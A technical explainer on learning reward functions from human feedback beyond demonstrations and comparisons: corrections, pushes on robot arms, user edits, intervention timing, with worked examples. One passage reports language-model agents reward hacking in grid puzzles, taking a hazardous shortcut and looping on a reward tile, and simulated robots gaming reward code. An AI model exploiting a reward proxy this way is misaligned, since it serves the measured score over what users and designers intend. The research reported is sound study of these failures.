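# Learning reward functions from corrections, negative examples, proxy rewards and other feedback beyond demonstrations and comparisons

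## How a human action becomes evidence about a reward function

Reward learning is a branch of artificial intelligence research that uses people's behaviour to infer what the system they are using should aim for. This aim is represented by a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state, action or course of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes this rule, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In reward learning, researchers instead infer the rule from human actions, such as demonstrating a task, picking the better of two answers, pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the machine off. Each of these actions is evidence about the true reward, the reward function that captures what the person actually wants and that the system cannot observe.

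### States, trajectories and weights

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines in the standard way. A state is the situation at one moment, such as where a robot is and what is around it. An action is what the system does in that state, and it leads to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions in one run, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

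A reward function could in principle be any function, and a handful of human actions is too little evidence to identify it. A common remedy is to assume that the reward is linear, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) did in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to learn from an expert. The designer lists some features, which are measured properties of the behaviour, such as whether a car has just hit another or is in the middle lane. The reward is the sum of these features, each multiplied by a weight, so only a short list of weights has to be learned. However, the designer may leave out a feature that people care about. Abbeel and Ng showed that their method then loses performance only in proportion to the part of the reward that the listed features fail to express, but more evidence cannot give a weight to a missing feature.

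The following example simplifies a grid world with a rug that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses to illustrate its framework. The numbers are invented. A robot has to cross a room. Reaching the goal adds 8 to its reward, and each step subtracts 1. The direct path takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of rug, while the detour takes 6 steps and avoids the rug. Each rug cell subtracts w, which the robot does not know. The owner either does not mind the rug (w = 0) or minds it a good deal (w = 3), and the robot initially gives the two equal probability.

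| Trajectory | Steps | Rug cells | Total reward | If w = 0 | If w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 4 | 2 | 8 − 4 − 2w | 4 | −2 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 8 − 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct path is best when w = 0, and the detour is best when w = 3. The best path changes at w = 1, so any rug penalty w above 1 produces the same behaviour in this room.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

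The weights w are hard to write down when a task involves many trade-offs. Abbeel and Ng gave the example of highway driving. A driver weighs the distance to the car in front, the distance to the curb and to pedestrians, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. They reported that, in practice, engineers tweak the weights until the behaviour looks right. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) still found this practice behind eight papers on self-driving, based on correspondence with the researchers. In all eight cases, they had started from a linear reward function and adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the trained car behaved acceptably.

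Tuning of this kind fits the reward to the situations the designer checked. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this problem. A designer has some training scenarios in mind and the reward works there, but then the system meets a new kind of terrain. A designer who tests the robot only in bare rooms can leave the rug out of the reward and see nothing wrong, because every value of w gives the same behaviour on a bare floor. In the room with the rug, if the true w is 3, that robot takes the direct path and earns −2, where the detour would have earned 2. The difference of 4 is the regret, which is the true reward lost by acting on the wrong reward function.

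Having a language model write the reward function has not removed the problem. In current systems, the model writes the reward as a short program, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the program based on the result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods. Most of the programs are still weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients. Two of the paper's authors also watched and rated what the trained policies did. On simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two policies that the researchers scripted by hand did about as well on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards and by rocking in place. Two raters who are also authors are a small panel and not an independent one, but rocking in place is clearly not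 walking. In a simulation of care work, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well even though it at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of a 300-kilogram load.

The same gap appears when language models act as agents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four models from 2025 a set of grid puzzles in which the observed reward differs from a hidden score for what the designer meant. In one puzzle, a short route runs through a hazardous region. All four models preferred it, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the observed reward against 13.39 on the hidden score. In a boat-racing puzzle, the same model repeatedly stepped on and off a single reward tile instead of lapping the course. This second case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts did not state the goal and the loop was a poor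 way to earn even the observed reward. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, lapped the course and beat GPT-5-mini on both scores.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Demonstrations and comparisons are the two standard alternatives to writing a reward function by hand. In a demonstration, a person shows the desired behaviour, and the system looks for a reward function that scores that behaviour highly. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng's version finds a policy whose features match the expert's on average. Since the reward is a weighted sum of those features, the policy earns nearly as much as the expert whatever the weights are. The method isn't guaranteed to find the true weights, but it doesn't need them as long as the system stays in the setting where the expert performed.

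Kaufmann and colleagues list the drawbacks of learning from demonstrations. Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstrations. The demonstrator has to be able to do the task well, and the system then has difficulty outperforming them. People also often don't behave the way they would want a machine to behave.

Comparisons require much less of a person, who only has to say which of two trajectories or answers is better and needs no skill at the task. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that comparisons are so common that many people use "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the method behind most chatbots, to mean only learning from comparisons. But each judgement carries little information, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn of causal confusion, where the learned reward credits something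 that merely accompanied the preferred behaviour. Explicit judgements are also scarce outside paid labelling. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who ever press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

Besides giving demonstrations and comparisons, people do many other things that bear on what they want, such as shoving a robot, saying something or pressing the off button. These actions are hard to interpret because reward functions score trajectories, and none of these is a trajectory.

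### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues proposed one method for all of these cases. It treats the human action as a choice, usually an implicit one, from a set of options, and assumes that the person tends to choose options with high true reward.

The choice set is the set of options the person is assumed to have picked from. In a comparison, the person is shown the choice set. In a demonstration, nobody lists it, so the modeller assumes it is every trajectory the person could have produced. An unlisted choice set is useful because the person can search through more options than anyone could display. But the modeller has to guess what it contains, and a wrong guess can lead to the wrong reward function.

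The other component is the grounding, which maps each option to the robot trajectories it stands for. In comparisons and demonstrations, each option is already a trajectory, so the grounding leaves it unchanged. Pressing the off button stands for the trajectory in which the robot continues until that moment and then stays where it is. When an option fits many trajectories, as an instruction usually does, its value is the average reward over them.

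The link between reward and choice is then a formula for Boltzmann-rational choice, in which the probability of picking an option grows exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the chosen option, r is a candidate reward function, ψ(c) is the trajectory that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula, so doubling every reward in the rug example has the same effect as doubling β.

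Once the formula gives the probability of a choice under each candidate reward function, Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

The new probability of a reward function is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed choice if that reward function were the true one.

Suppose the owner of the rug sees the direct path and the detour side by side and picks the detour, with β = 1. If w = 3, the detour scores 2 and the direct path −2, so the probability of picking the detour is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−2)) = 0.982. If w = 0, the scores are 2 and 4, and the probability is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(4)) = 0.119. Each value of w had a probability of 0.5 before the choice, so the probability of w = 3 is now 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.119) = 0.892. If the owner had picked the direct path, it would have fallen to 0.020.

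The answer changes the robot's belief substantially but leaves its route the same. At even odds, the expected rug cost was already 1.5 per cell, so the direct path was worth 1 on average and the detour 2. A robot maximising expected reward would therefore have gone round the rug anyway, and only the other answer would have changed its behaviour.

If the owner instead demonstrates the detour, the choice set contains all three trajectories. The likelihoods become 0.867 for w = 3 and 0.117 for w = 0, so the probability of w = 3 is 0.881, slightly lower than after the comparison. The probability is lower even though the owner chose the detour over two alternatives instead of one, because the extra alternative, standing still, mostly bears on whether the goal is worth the walk, and we treat the value of the goal as known in this example.

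### Large β, where choices become inequalities

As β approaches infinity, the probability that the modeled person chooses anything other than a highest-reward option approaches zero. In the limit, the probabilistic model reduces to the constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as that of every other option in the choice set. Each piece of feedback rules out the reward functions that violate its inequalities, and the remaining functions make up the feasible reward region.

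If the reward is linear, choosing one trajectory over another implies that the weights multiplied by the difference in features, chosen minus rejected, must not be negative. The detour has two more steps than the direct path and two fewer rug cells, and both reach the goal. Picking the detour therefore means −2 + 2w ≥ 0, or w ≥ 1, which rules out w = 0. The goal cancels, so this comparison gives no information about how much the goal matters, as Jeon and colleagues found in their rug world. The demonstration adds a second inequality, that the detour is at least as good as standing still. If the value of the goal were unknown, this inequality would imply that the goal is worth at least the 6 steps it takes to get there.

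Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, work entirely in this limit. They write demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as inequalities of this form, so they can measure the effect of any mixture of feedback by the volume of weights that remain possible. In this limit a single careless answer can permanently rule out the true reward, whereas with finite β mistakes only slow the learning down. In the rug comparison, the probability of w = 3 after one answer is 0.766 at β = 0.5, 0.892 at β = 1 and 0.982 at β = 2, so the conclusion depends in good part on how careful we assume the owner is.

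### Where the exponential comes from

People do not compute exponentials when they push a robot away, so the formula needs some justification. Jeon and colleagues justify it in terms of satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an option that is good enough. If all we know about a person is that their choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount, the Boltzmann distribution adds no further assumptions, because it has the greatest entropy of all probability distributions with that average shortfall. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

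The entropy argument is sound for any one reward function. Using it to compare reward functions, as Bayes' rule does, requires a further assumption, because the same β can imply different average losses under different reward functions. In the rug comparison, β = 1 implies an average loss of about 0.24 if w = 0 and about 0.07 if w = 3. Using the same β for both therefore assumes that the owner is more careful when more is at stake. That may well be true of people, but the entropy argument does not establish it.

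A different defence of Boltzmann rationality starts from axioms. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) requires that better options be more likely and that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is on offer. With three or more options, the odds must then be exponential in that difference, because the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C must equal the odds of A over C, and only an exponential turns added differences into multiplied odds. With just two options, any increasing function of the difference would satisfy the axioms, so they do not single out the Boltzmann formula. Pitis also intends the axioms as a standard for how an artificial agent should choose, rather than as a finding about people.

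The axioms do show that we should expect trouble when options resemble each other. Suppose the room has a second detour, a mirror image of the first on the other side of the rug. An owner who does not mind the rug should be about as likely as before to go round it. But the formula counts the new path as a separate option, so when the owner chooses between the direct path and the detours, the probability of going round rises from 0.119 to 0.213. A choice set of all possible trajectories contains many such near-duplicates.

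### Nine kinds of evidence

Jeon and colleagues specified a choice set for each of nine types of feedback from earlier research. The last column below draws on their discussion and on the classification by Kaufmann and colleagues. It shows the typical case, and there are exceptions, such as a person pressing an off button to communicate something.

| Type of feedback | Options the person is assumed to choose from | On purpose or leaked |
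|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | On purpose |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have carried out | Usually on purpose |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot at that moment | Either |
| Improvement | The robot's own trajectory and the person's better version of it | Usually on purpose |
| Off | Switching the robot off, or doing nothing | Leaked |
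| Language | Every instruction that would have made sense in the setting | On purpose |
| Proxy reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | On purpose |
| Reward and punishment | A plus or a minus for what the robot did | On purpose |
| Initial state | Every state in which people could have left the world | Leaked |

The scheme fits some types of feedback better than others. Jeon and colleagues say they had to alter the original methods somewhat for the off button, for reward and punishment, and for the initial state, and they do not expect the scheme to cover every kind of feedback. Numerical ratings also fit poorly. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses the same formalism for six types, and its entry for ratings lets the person choose a score but maps every score to the same trajectory. Under the Boltzmann formula, all the scores would then be equally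 likely, so the scheme needs a further assumption to connect the score to the reward. The scheme does express each type of feedback it covers as a probability given the reward. If separate pieces of feedback are independent given the reward, these probabilities multiply, which is the basis for combining types and for choosing which one to ask for next.

The distinction in the last column affects how much evidence is available. People give some feedback to inform the system, and they have to stop what they are doing to give it. Other information comes from behaviour that has a different purpose. Someone who hits the off button wants to save the vase, and someone who walks round a carpet for years wants to keep it clean. This second kind of evidence takes no extra effort from the person, and there may be far more of it.

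Chang and colleagues tried to use a source of this kind for chatbots. They recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers who were reading answers from language models. Reward models given only the text predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%, but the researchers chose the most useful measurements using the full data set before testing, which probably inflates that figure. Their method also does not use a choice set. It learns the link between behaviour and preference from cases where the workers stated their preference, so somebody still has to give explicit feedback first.

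How a robot should interpret an action also depends on the person's intent. A person who knows that the robot is learning may act so as to teach it, for example by making an exaggeratedly wide detour round the rug, where someone who only wanted to reach the goal would have skirted the edge. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which intent is safer to assume when the robot cannot tell the two apart. They proved that in games where the human and the robot share a payoff, the literal reading, which assumes the person is not trying to teach, is more robust to being wrong. Their experiments with human data supported the same conclusion. The Boltzmann formula, applied directly to the reward of the trajectory, is a literal reading. A system that uses it will miss some of what a deliberate teacher was trying to convey, but according to Milli and Dragan's result, that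 is a safer error than assuming someone is teaching when they are not.

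## Corrections and improvements, from pushing a robot arm to editing a draft

Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a mug too high above the table can push the arm down. The push is brief and acts at one point on the arm's path, so to learn from it, the robot needs a grounding that maps the push to a complete trajectory.

Most robots that people can safely push don't learn from being pushed. Under impedance control, the standard method, the arm behaves as if springs tied it to its planned path. If someone pushes down an arm that is carrying a mug too high, it gives way but rises again when they let go, so they have to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) reasoned that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, in which case the reward function behind its plan is probably wrong too. They therefore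 treated the push as evidence about the correct reward function.

### From one push to a whole trajectory

The method bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U_H

Here ξ_R is the robot's planned trajectory, a list of arm positions over time, and ξ_H is the trajectory the person presumably wants. U_H is the force of the push at the current moment and zero at all others, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A determines how the bend spreads. If A were the identity matrix, only the pushed point would move, and the arm would have to jump to it and back. Bajcsy and colleagues chose an A that measures a change to the path by the acceleration it adds. A sudden jump adds a lot of acceleration, so multiplying by A⁻¹ turns a push at one moment into a gradual bend on both sides of it.

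*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) extended the work using velocity in place of acceleration, which makes a small example easier to follow. Suppose a trajectory consists of the mug's height at five successive moments, with the first and last fixed. For the three heights that can change, A has 2 on its diagonal and −1 next to it. A push that lowers the middle point by 10 centimetres then lowers the points on either side by 5 centimetres.

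The robot treats ξ_H as a Boltzmann-rational choice among all the trajectories the person could have asked for:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ∝ exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The weights are θ, and Φ(ξ_H) sums each feature along the trajectory. The last term represents effort, so the model treats people as less likely to ask for a trajectory the further it is from the robot's plan.

In the rug example, suppose a push can put the robot on any of three paths: the direct path, the detour, or a longer detour of 8 steps, which also avoids the rug and has a reward of 8 − 8 = 0. The owner pushes the robot onto the shorter detour. With β = 1 and no penalty for effort, the probability of w = 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.881. A demonstration of the shorter detour gives the same result, because the longer detour happens to have the same reward as standing still.

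A real arm can follow far too many trajectories for the robot to add them all up while somebody is holding it. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore approximate the sum from the robot's current plan, and they keep a single best guess of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set. This leaves an update that the robot can run during the push:

θ_new = θ_old + α (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))

The robot compares the bent trajectory with its own plan and raises the weight of each feature that increased, in proportion to the increase. α sets the step size. The robot then replans with the new weights and repeats this until the person lets go. In a simulation by Losey and colleagues where the person behaved as the model assumes, this shortcut had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that kept a full probability distribution over the weights.

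Learning the weights, rather than just keeping the bent path, lets one push affect parts of the task that the person never touched. If somebody pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the new plan also keeps further from the next. Losey and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation where the arm carried coffee over a laptop. The robot that only bent its path needed more corrections, because each push fixed only a short stretch. The robot that updated its weights avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections.

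### The user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds. A seven-jointed arm carried a cup across a shared workspace and made a different mistake in each of three tasks: tilting the cup, carrying it too high above the table, and passing over a laptop. Participants tried each task twice with the learning robot and twice with a robot that used only impedance control, for a total of 120 runs of 15 seconds each.

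With the learning robot, people used less total force and pushed for less time, and the arm stayed closer to the desired behaviour (p < 0.0001 for all three measures). On seven-point scales, they rated it 5.10 for how well it understood them, against 1.70 for impedance control, and 5.10 for how little effort it required, against 1.25. But they did not find it more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

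These differences are large, but the baseline was weak, because a robot under impedance control is designed to return to its original, mistaken path after a push. The learning task was also small. The researchers chose the desired behaviour and showed it to participants beforehand. In each task, the robot already had the relevant feature and had to learn only one weight. The study therefore shows that people can set a weight by pushing the robot, but not that a robot can work out what they care about from many possible features, let alone when the relevant feature is missing.

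### When a push changes too much

A push rarely changes only one thing. Someone who presses the arm down towards the table may also tilt the cup, and the update then changes the weight on tilt too. The same can happen in the rug room if the robot is also unsure of the step cost. Suppose it starts with w = 0, a step cost of 1 and α = 0.3, and the owner pushes it from the direct path onto the detour. The push removes 2 rug cells and adds 2 steps, so the rug penalty rises to 0.6 and the step cost falls to 0.4. The robot now prefers the detour, by 5.6 to 5.2, as the owner wanted. But its step cost is now too low. On a bare floor, it would set off for a goal 10 steps away, expecting a reward of 4 when the true reward is −2.

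Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. Their remedy assumes that people correct one feature at a time, so the robot updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. They first tried it on a simulated person who wanted the cup nearer the table but also tended to pull it towards themselves. This person had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight and 3.56 when it updated only one.

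Results with twelve real participants were more mixed. When the robot had both the height and the angle of the cup wrong, updating one weight at a time brought it closer to the true weights. When only the height was wrong, this method was better at leaving the angle unchanged but worse at learning the height. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, but people spent no less time or force correcting the robot. The rule also depends on the intended feature changing the most. In the rug room, both features change by 2, so the robot would have to break a tie and might well pick the step cost.

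Several pushes in a row can also mislead the robot if it learns from each one separately. Someone steering an arm around a laptop may lift it and then lower it. The first push suggests that the arm should be higher and the second that it should be lower, although both are part of the same manoeuvre. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by learning from the whole sequence, whereas the earlier online methods treated each push as independent.

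### Moving the object instead of the robot

In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (October 2026), Ngui, McBeth and Amato avoid the ambiguity by having the person correct the scene. The robot replays the same motion while the person moves objects, in virtual or augmented reality, until the motion becomes acceptable. Since the robot's speed, posture and path length stay the same, only the change in the objects' positions can explain why the motion became acceptable. People can also use scene edits to express preferences they couldn't express by pushing the arm, such as that a cup should stand away from a laptop whatever the arm does.

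Ngui and colleagues trained several models on traces, which are recorded movements from a bad situation to a good one. In the most informative test, the robot arm had to avoid a laptop but not the cup beside it. When the traces showed the robot moving away, every model marked the area around both objects as bad. When the traces showed the laptop moving away, the model that described each object by its position relative to the robot's hand marked roughly the right area. Two models that used a graph of the whole scene marked too wide an area, and an earlier method that used only the objects' positions failed. The researchers made all the traces themselves and have not yet studied whether ordinary users would produce traces as clean, or would think of moving the laptop.

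The rug example suggests that this clarity comes with less information about how strong a preference is. Suppose the owner drags the rug out of the way and lets the robot take the direct path. The robot compares two scenes with the same 4 steps, one with 2 rug cells on the path and one with none. The step terms cancel, so the robot no longer mistakenly learns that extra steps matter little. The edit shows which object matters, but it implies only that 4 ≥ 4 − 2w, which holds for any w ≥ 0. The push onto the detour implied w ≥ 1, meaning that avoiding the rug matters at least as much as saving two steps. With β = 1, the edit raises the probability of w = 3 only to 0.666, because an owner who doesn't mind the rug would be equally happy with either scene. Ngui and colleagues plan to recover the size of a preference by having people stop their edits exactly at the boundary of what they would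 accept.

### Improvements, where the choice set has two members

Learning from an improvement requires fewer assumptions about what the person could have done. The person supplies a trajectory somewhat better than the robot's, and the choice set contains only those two trajectories. In the rug room, this matters when the owner pushes too far and the robot ends up on the longer detour. The table gives the probability of w = 3 after each push, with β = 1.

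| Where the push puts the robot | Read as a correction (three paths) | Read as an improvement (two paths) |
|---|---|---|
| Detour, 6 steps | 0.881 | 0.892 |
| Longer detour, 8 steps | 0.881 | 0.980 |

Neither detour touches the rug, so when all three paths are in the choice set, the robot infers the same w whichever detour the owner picks. When the choice set contains only the direct path and the longer detour, the robot concludes that the owner accepted four extra steps to stay off the rug. That conclusion is too strong if the owner just pushed too hard.

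The improvement reading works better when β is very large and choices become inequalities. No value of w makes the longer detour the best of the three paths, so a robot that read the detour as the owner's best choice would rule out every reward function. Reading it as an improvement requires only that 0 ≥ 4 − 2w, or w ≥ 2, which w = 3 satisfies.

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) built a complete system on this weaker assumption in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. The user could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list on a touch screen, move one point of the path by hand while the arm was in a weightless mode, or drag that point in a simulator. The robot then updated its weights by adding the features of the better trajectory and subtracting those of the trajectory it had proposed. Bajcsy and colleagues note that their rule becomes this one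 if the person's trajectory is the robot's trajectory with one point moved.

Jain and colleagues also proved an upper limit on such a robot's average regret, assuming that the user's corrections close, on average, at least a fraction κ of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one. In the rug room with w = 3, the direct path scores −2 and the best path 2, so correcting the direct path to the longer detour, which scores 0, closes half the gap and κ is 0.5. After T rounds, the limit is proportional to 1/(κ√T), so halving κ doubles it and quadrupling the number of rounds halves it. Random mistakes average out, but if users consistently fall short of κ, the shortfall adds a term to the limit that need not shrink with more rounds.

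Their experiments covered 35 household tasks and 16 supermarket checkout tasks, such as moving a knife near a person or carrying eggs. Experts had rated 3,400 trajectories, and the researchers used these ratings to score each method's top-ranked choice, with 1 as a perfect score. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the system averaged 0.89 on the checkout tasks and 0.85 on the household ones. Hand-coded preferences scored 0.57 and 0.44. A method that received the same feedback but treated every improvement as an optimal demonstration scored 0.45 and 0.54. This last comparison is the most direct support for treating corrections as improvements rather than optimal demonstrations. Jain and colleagues attribute the gap to the contradictory examples the other method accumulated.

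Seven students also trained real robots on ten tasks each. They needed about five pieces of feedback per task, and the five students who used the checkout robot took 5.5 minutes on average. The students mostly chose from the ranked list on easy tasks and turned to moving the arm by hand on harder ones, where every trajectory in the list might be bad.

### When people step in

The methods so far use the direction of a push and ignore its timing. If someone watches a robot for ten seconds before touching it, that suggests the first nine were tolerable, or at least not worth interrupting. In the three-path version of the rug room, if the owner watches the robot cross the rug and does nothing, the formula lowers the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to 0.018. The update rule used by Bajcsy and colleagues leaves the estimate unchanged in this case, because without a push there is no difference in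 features.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether the timing of a person's intervention helps a robot work out where the person wants an object to go. They used recordings of 120 people, who each supervised an arm 64 times as it put blocks into coloured holes. Some of the arm's plans contained deliberate errors. The researchers trained one model to predict when a person would step in, given the robot's motion and a candidate target. They then used Bayes' rule to infer the target from the moment the person actually stepped in, giving more probability to targets that made that moment likely. They combined this with a second model, which used where the hand gripped the robot and the direction it first moved.

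Timing helped at the start of a correction, which could let a robot begin to help before the person has finished pushing. For corrections made within the first 90% of the robot's path, the model that combined timing and position located the target better than either alone. When later corrections were included, it did worse than position alone. Timing also added nothing once the release point was known, because people in this task usually let go very near the target.

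The study also found that a model with seven measurements of the robot's motion predicted interventions better than one that used only a Boltzmann score for the efficiency of the path. This suggests that people react to more than falling reward, though it doesn't refute the Boltzmann formula in general as a description of when people intervene, because efficiency is only part of what they care about. Wang and colleagues had earlier found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent, so an early push may partly reflect the person's opinion of the robot.

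In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (November 2026), Wang and Fitzgerald turned the same kind of evidence into comparisons. They took 876 corrections from the same recordings and split each at the moment of intervention. After that moment, the corrected path counts as better than the path the robot had planned. They assumed that the situation had been getting steadily worse until the intervention, so each earlier moment counts as better than the next. They then trained neural networks to give every moment a value that agrees with these comparisons.

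The two halves were useful for different things. Comparing the corrected and planned paths point by point worked much better for finding the target than comparing them as wholes. In the tuning runs, the average distance from the correct answer (measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 0.073 for point-by-point comparisons and 0.703 for whole paths. A linear value function scored 1.574 with the same point-by-point comparisons, which is a reason for caution about the linear rewards that most of the methods above assume. The comparisons from before the intervention were best for predicting when the person would step in, with an error of about 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 for the point-by-point comparisons. A model that combined both halves did well on both tasks, and about as well with people whose corrections it was not trained on.

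Training for the target-finding task also used the true targets, so its results do not show that what people want can be learned from the comparisons alone. No robot has yet acted on the learned values. The assumption that value declines steadily is too strict for some cases. In the rug room, a first step across bare floor is harmless, but the robot would count it as a change for the worse if the owner intervened later. Wang and Fitzgerald tried an alternative in which value rises to a peak and then falls. It fits that case better but did worse on both tasks.

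### Editing a draft

People also correct language models, for instance by rewriting an email the model drafted. The grounding is simpler than for a robot arm because the edited text is already a complete answer, so nobody has to guess how a local change would spread. Users make these edits anyway before sending the email, so providing the evidence takes no extra work.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (January 2026) describes several ways to train a model on users' edits. A developer can fine-tune the model to reproduce the edited text, which treats the edit as a demonstration. The paper warns that this can lead to suboptimal behaviour. One reason, as with the longer detour, is that an edited draft may be better than the original without being the best the user could imagine. A developer can instead treat the edit as an improvement and train the model to prefer the edited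 text to the original, using the same algorithms as for ordinary comparisons. A developer can also use the size of the edit directly as a penalty, so that the model earns more reward when users change less.

In the comparisons that developers usually collect, the model writes both answers independently, and they can differ in dozens of ways. An edited draft is mostly identical to the original and differs only where the user changed it. But a person wrote part of the edited version and none of the original, so a model could learn to favour signs of human writing instead of what the user wanted.

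*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this research. Its system has a language model explain each edit in words, for example that the user prefers bullet points, and stores this description with the document it came from. When a new document arrives, the system looks up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents, merges them, and adds the result to the prompt, without fine-tuning the model. The user can read and edit the description, which is hardly possible with a list of learned weights.

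The test had 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, played the user, with a different hidden preference for each type of document. Each round's score, where lower was better, was the edit distance, the smallest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version.

| Method | Total edit distance, summaries | Total edit distance, emails |
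|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents, learned from early edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| Best version of the method by Gao and colleagues | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference given in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

The method reduced editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, though a large gap to the true preference remained. Using a single description for all documents made the summaries worse than no learning, because it applied the user's preference for one type of document to the others. The method also identified preferences less reliably than the reductions in editing suggest. For summaries, the learned description was closest to the correct preference about half the time, compared with 20% by chance.

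There is much less evidence from people. Seven acquaintances of the researchers preferred the method's summaries to those of the best competing method in 73.3% of 15 pairs. Three people also edited a mixed set of 20 summaries to fit a preference the researchers gave them. They left 60% of the method's summaries unchanged, compared with 76.7% of those written with the true preference in the prompt.

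### What people leave unedited

One objection to learning from corrections is that people fix what is easy to fix. A user will correct a misspelt name in a report but may leave a weak argument alone, because fixing it would mean rewriting three pages. A system trained on those edits would learn to reward correct names but not strong arguments. The user may also throw the draft away and start again, which leaves no edit to learn from.

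The rug example shows how large this error can be. If pushing takes no effort, the probability of w = 3 falls to 0.018 when the owner lets the robot cross the rug. But if the effort of a push subtracts 6 units from the owner's reward, even an owner with w = 3 will usually let the robot cross, since the detour would gain them only 4. With this effort included, the full Boltzmann formula gives w = 3 a probability of 0.464 after no push, barely below its starting value. A robot that ignores the effort would still lower the probability to 0.018 and become almost certain that the rug does not matter, even though the owner may only have been reluctant to get up.

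Gao and colleagues' method is open to this error. If the edit distance falls below a set threshold, the system keeps the description it used and stores it as correct for that document. They chose this rule because a language model asked to explain a tiny edit would answer that the user has no preference. But the rule also counts a draft that the user gave up on as a success. Their experiments could not have exposed this problem, because the simulated user checked each draft against its hidden preference and edited any that failed, however much work that took. The human editors had instructions to do the same.

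Edit distance is also a poor measure of effort and importance. Deleting a 200-token paragraph takes two seconds and counts as 200, while finding the one place where a contract needs the word "not" may take an hour and counts as 1. Training a model to minimise edit distance therefore rewards it much more for getting long passages roughly right than for getting the "not" right.

Chat assistants offer a partial remedy, because users can ask for a change instead of making it. Asking for a stronger argument takes about as much typing as asking for a corrected name, so the effort of making a change should distort these requests less. *Edit Recommendation* (2026), published in November, tests whether language models can predict such requests from the conversation, so that an assistant could offer the likeliest ones as buttons. It finds that some real requests are inherently difficult to anticipate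 from context. A system can learn the most from these requests, because it couldn't have worked out what they express beforehand. Buttons would make asking even easier, but they would also change the choice set, because a user who clicks one is picking from a short list that the model wrote, which may not include the change they wanted most.

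## Negative examples, from failed attempts to punishment

A correction or an edit gives the system a better version of what it did, but often nobody has one to offer. A learner driver who clips the kerb leaves a record of how not to park, and a person can scold a robot without knowing how to steer it. Such evidence is plentiful, because people learn many tasks by trial and error and can usually tell whether an attempt worked. To use it, the system has to infer what the person would have preferred from only what they rejected.

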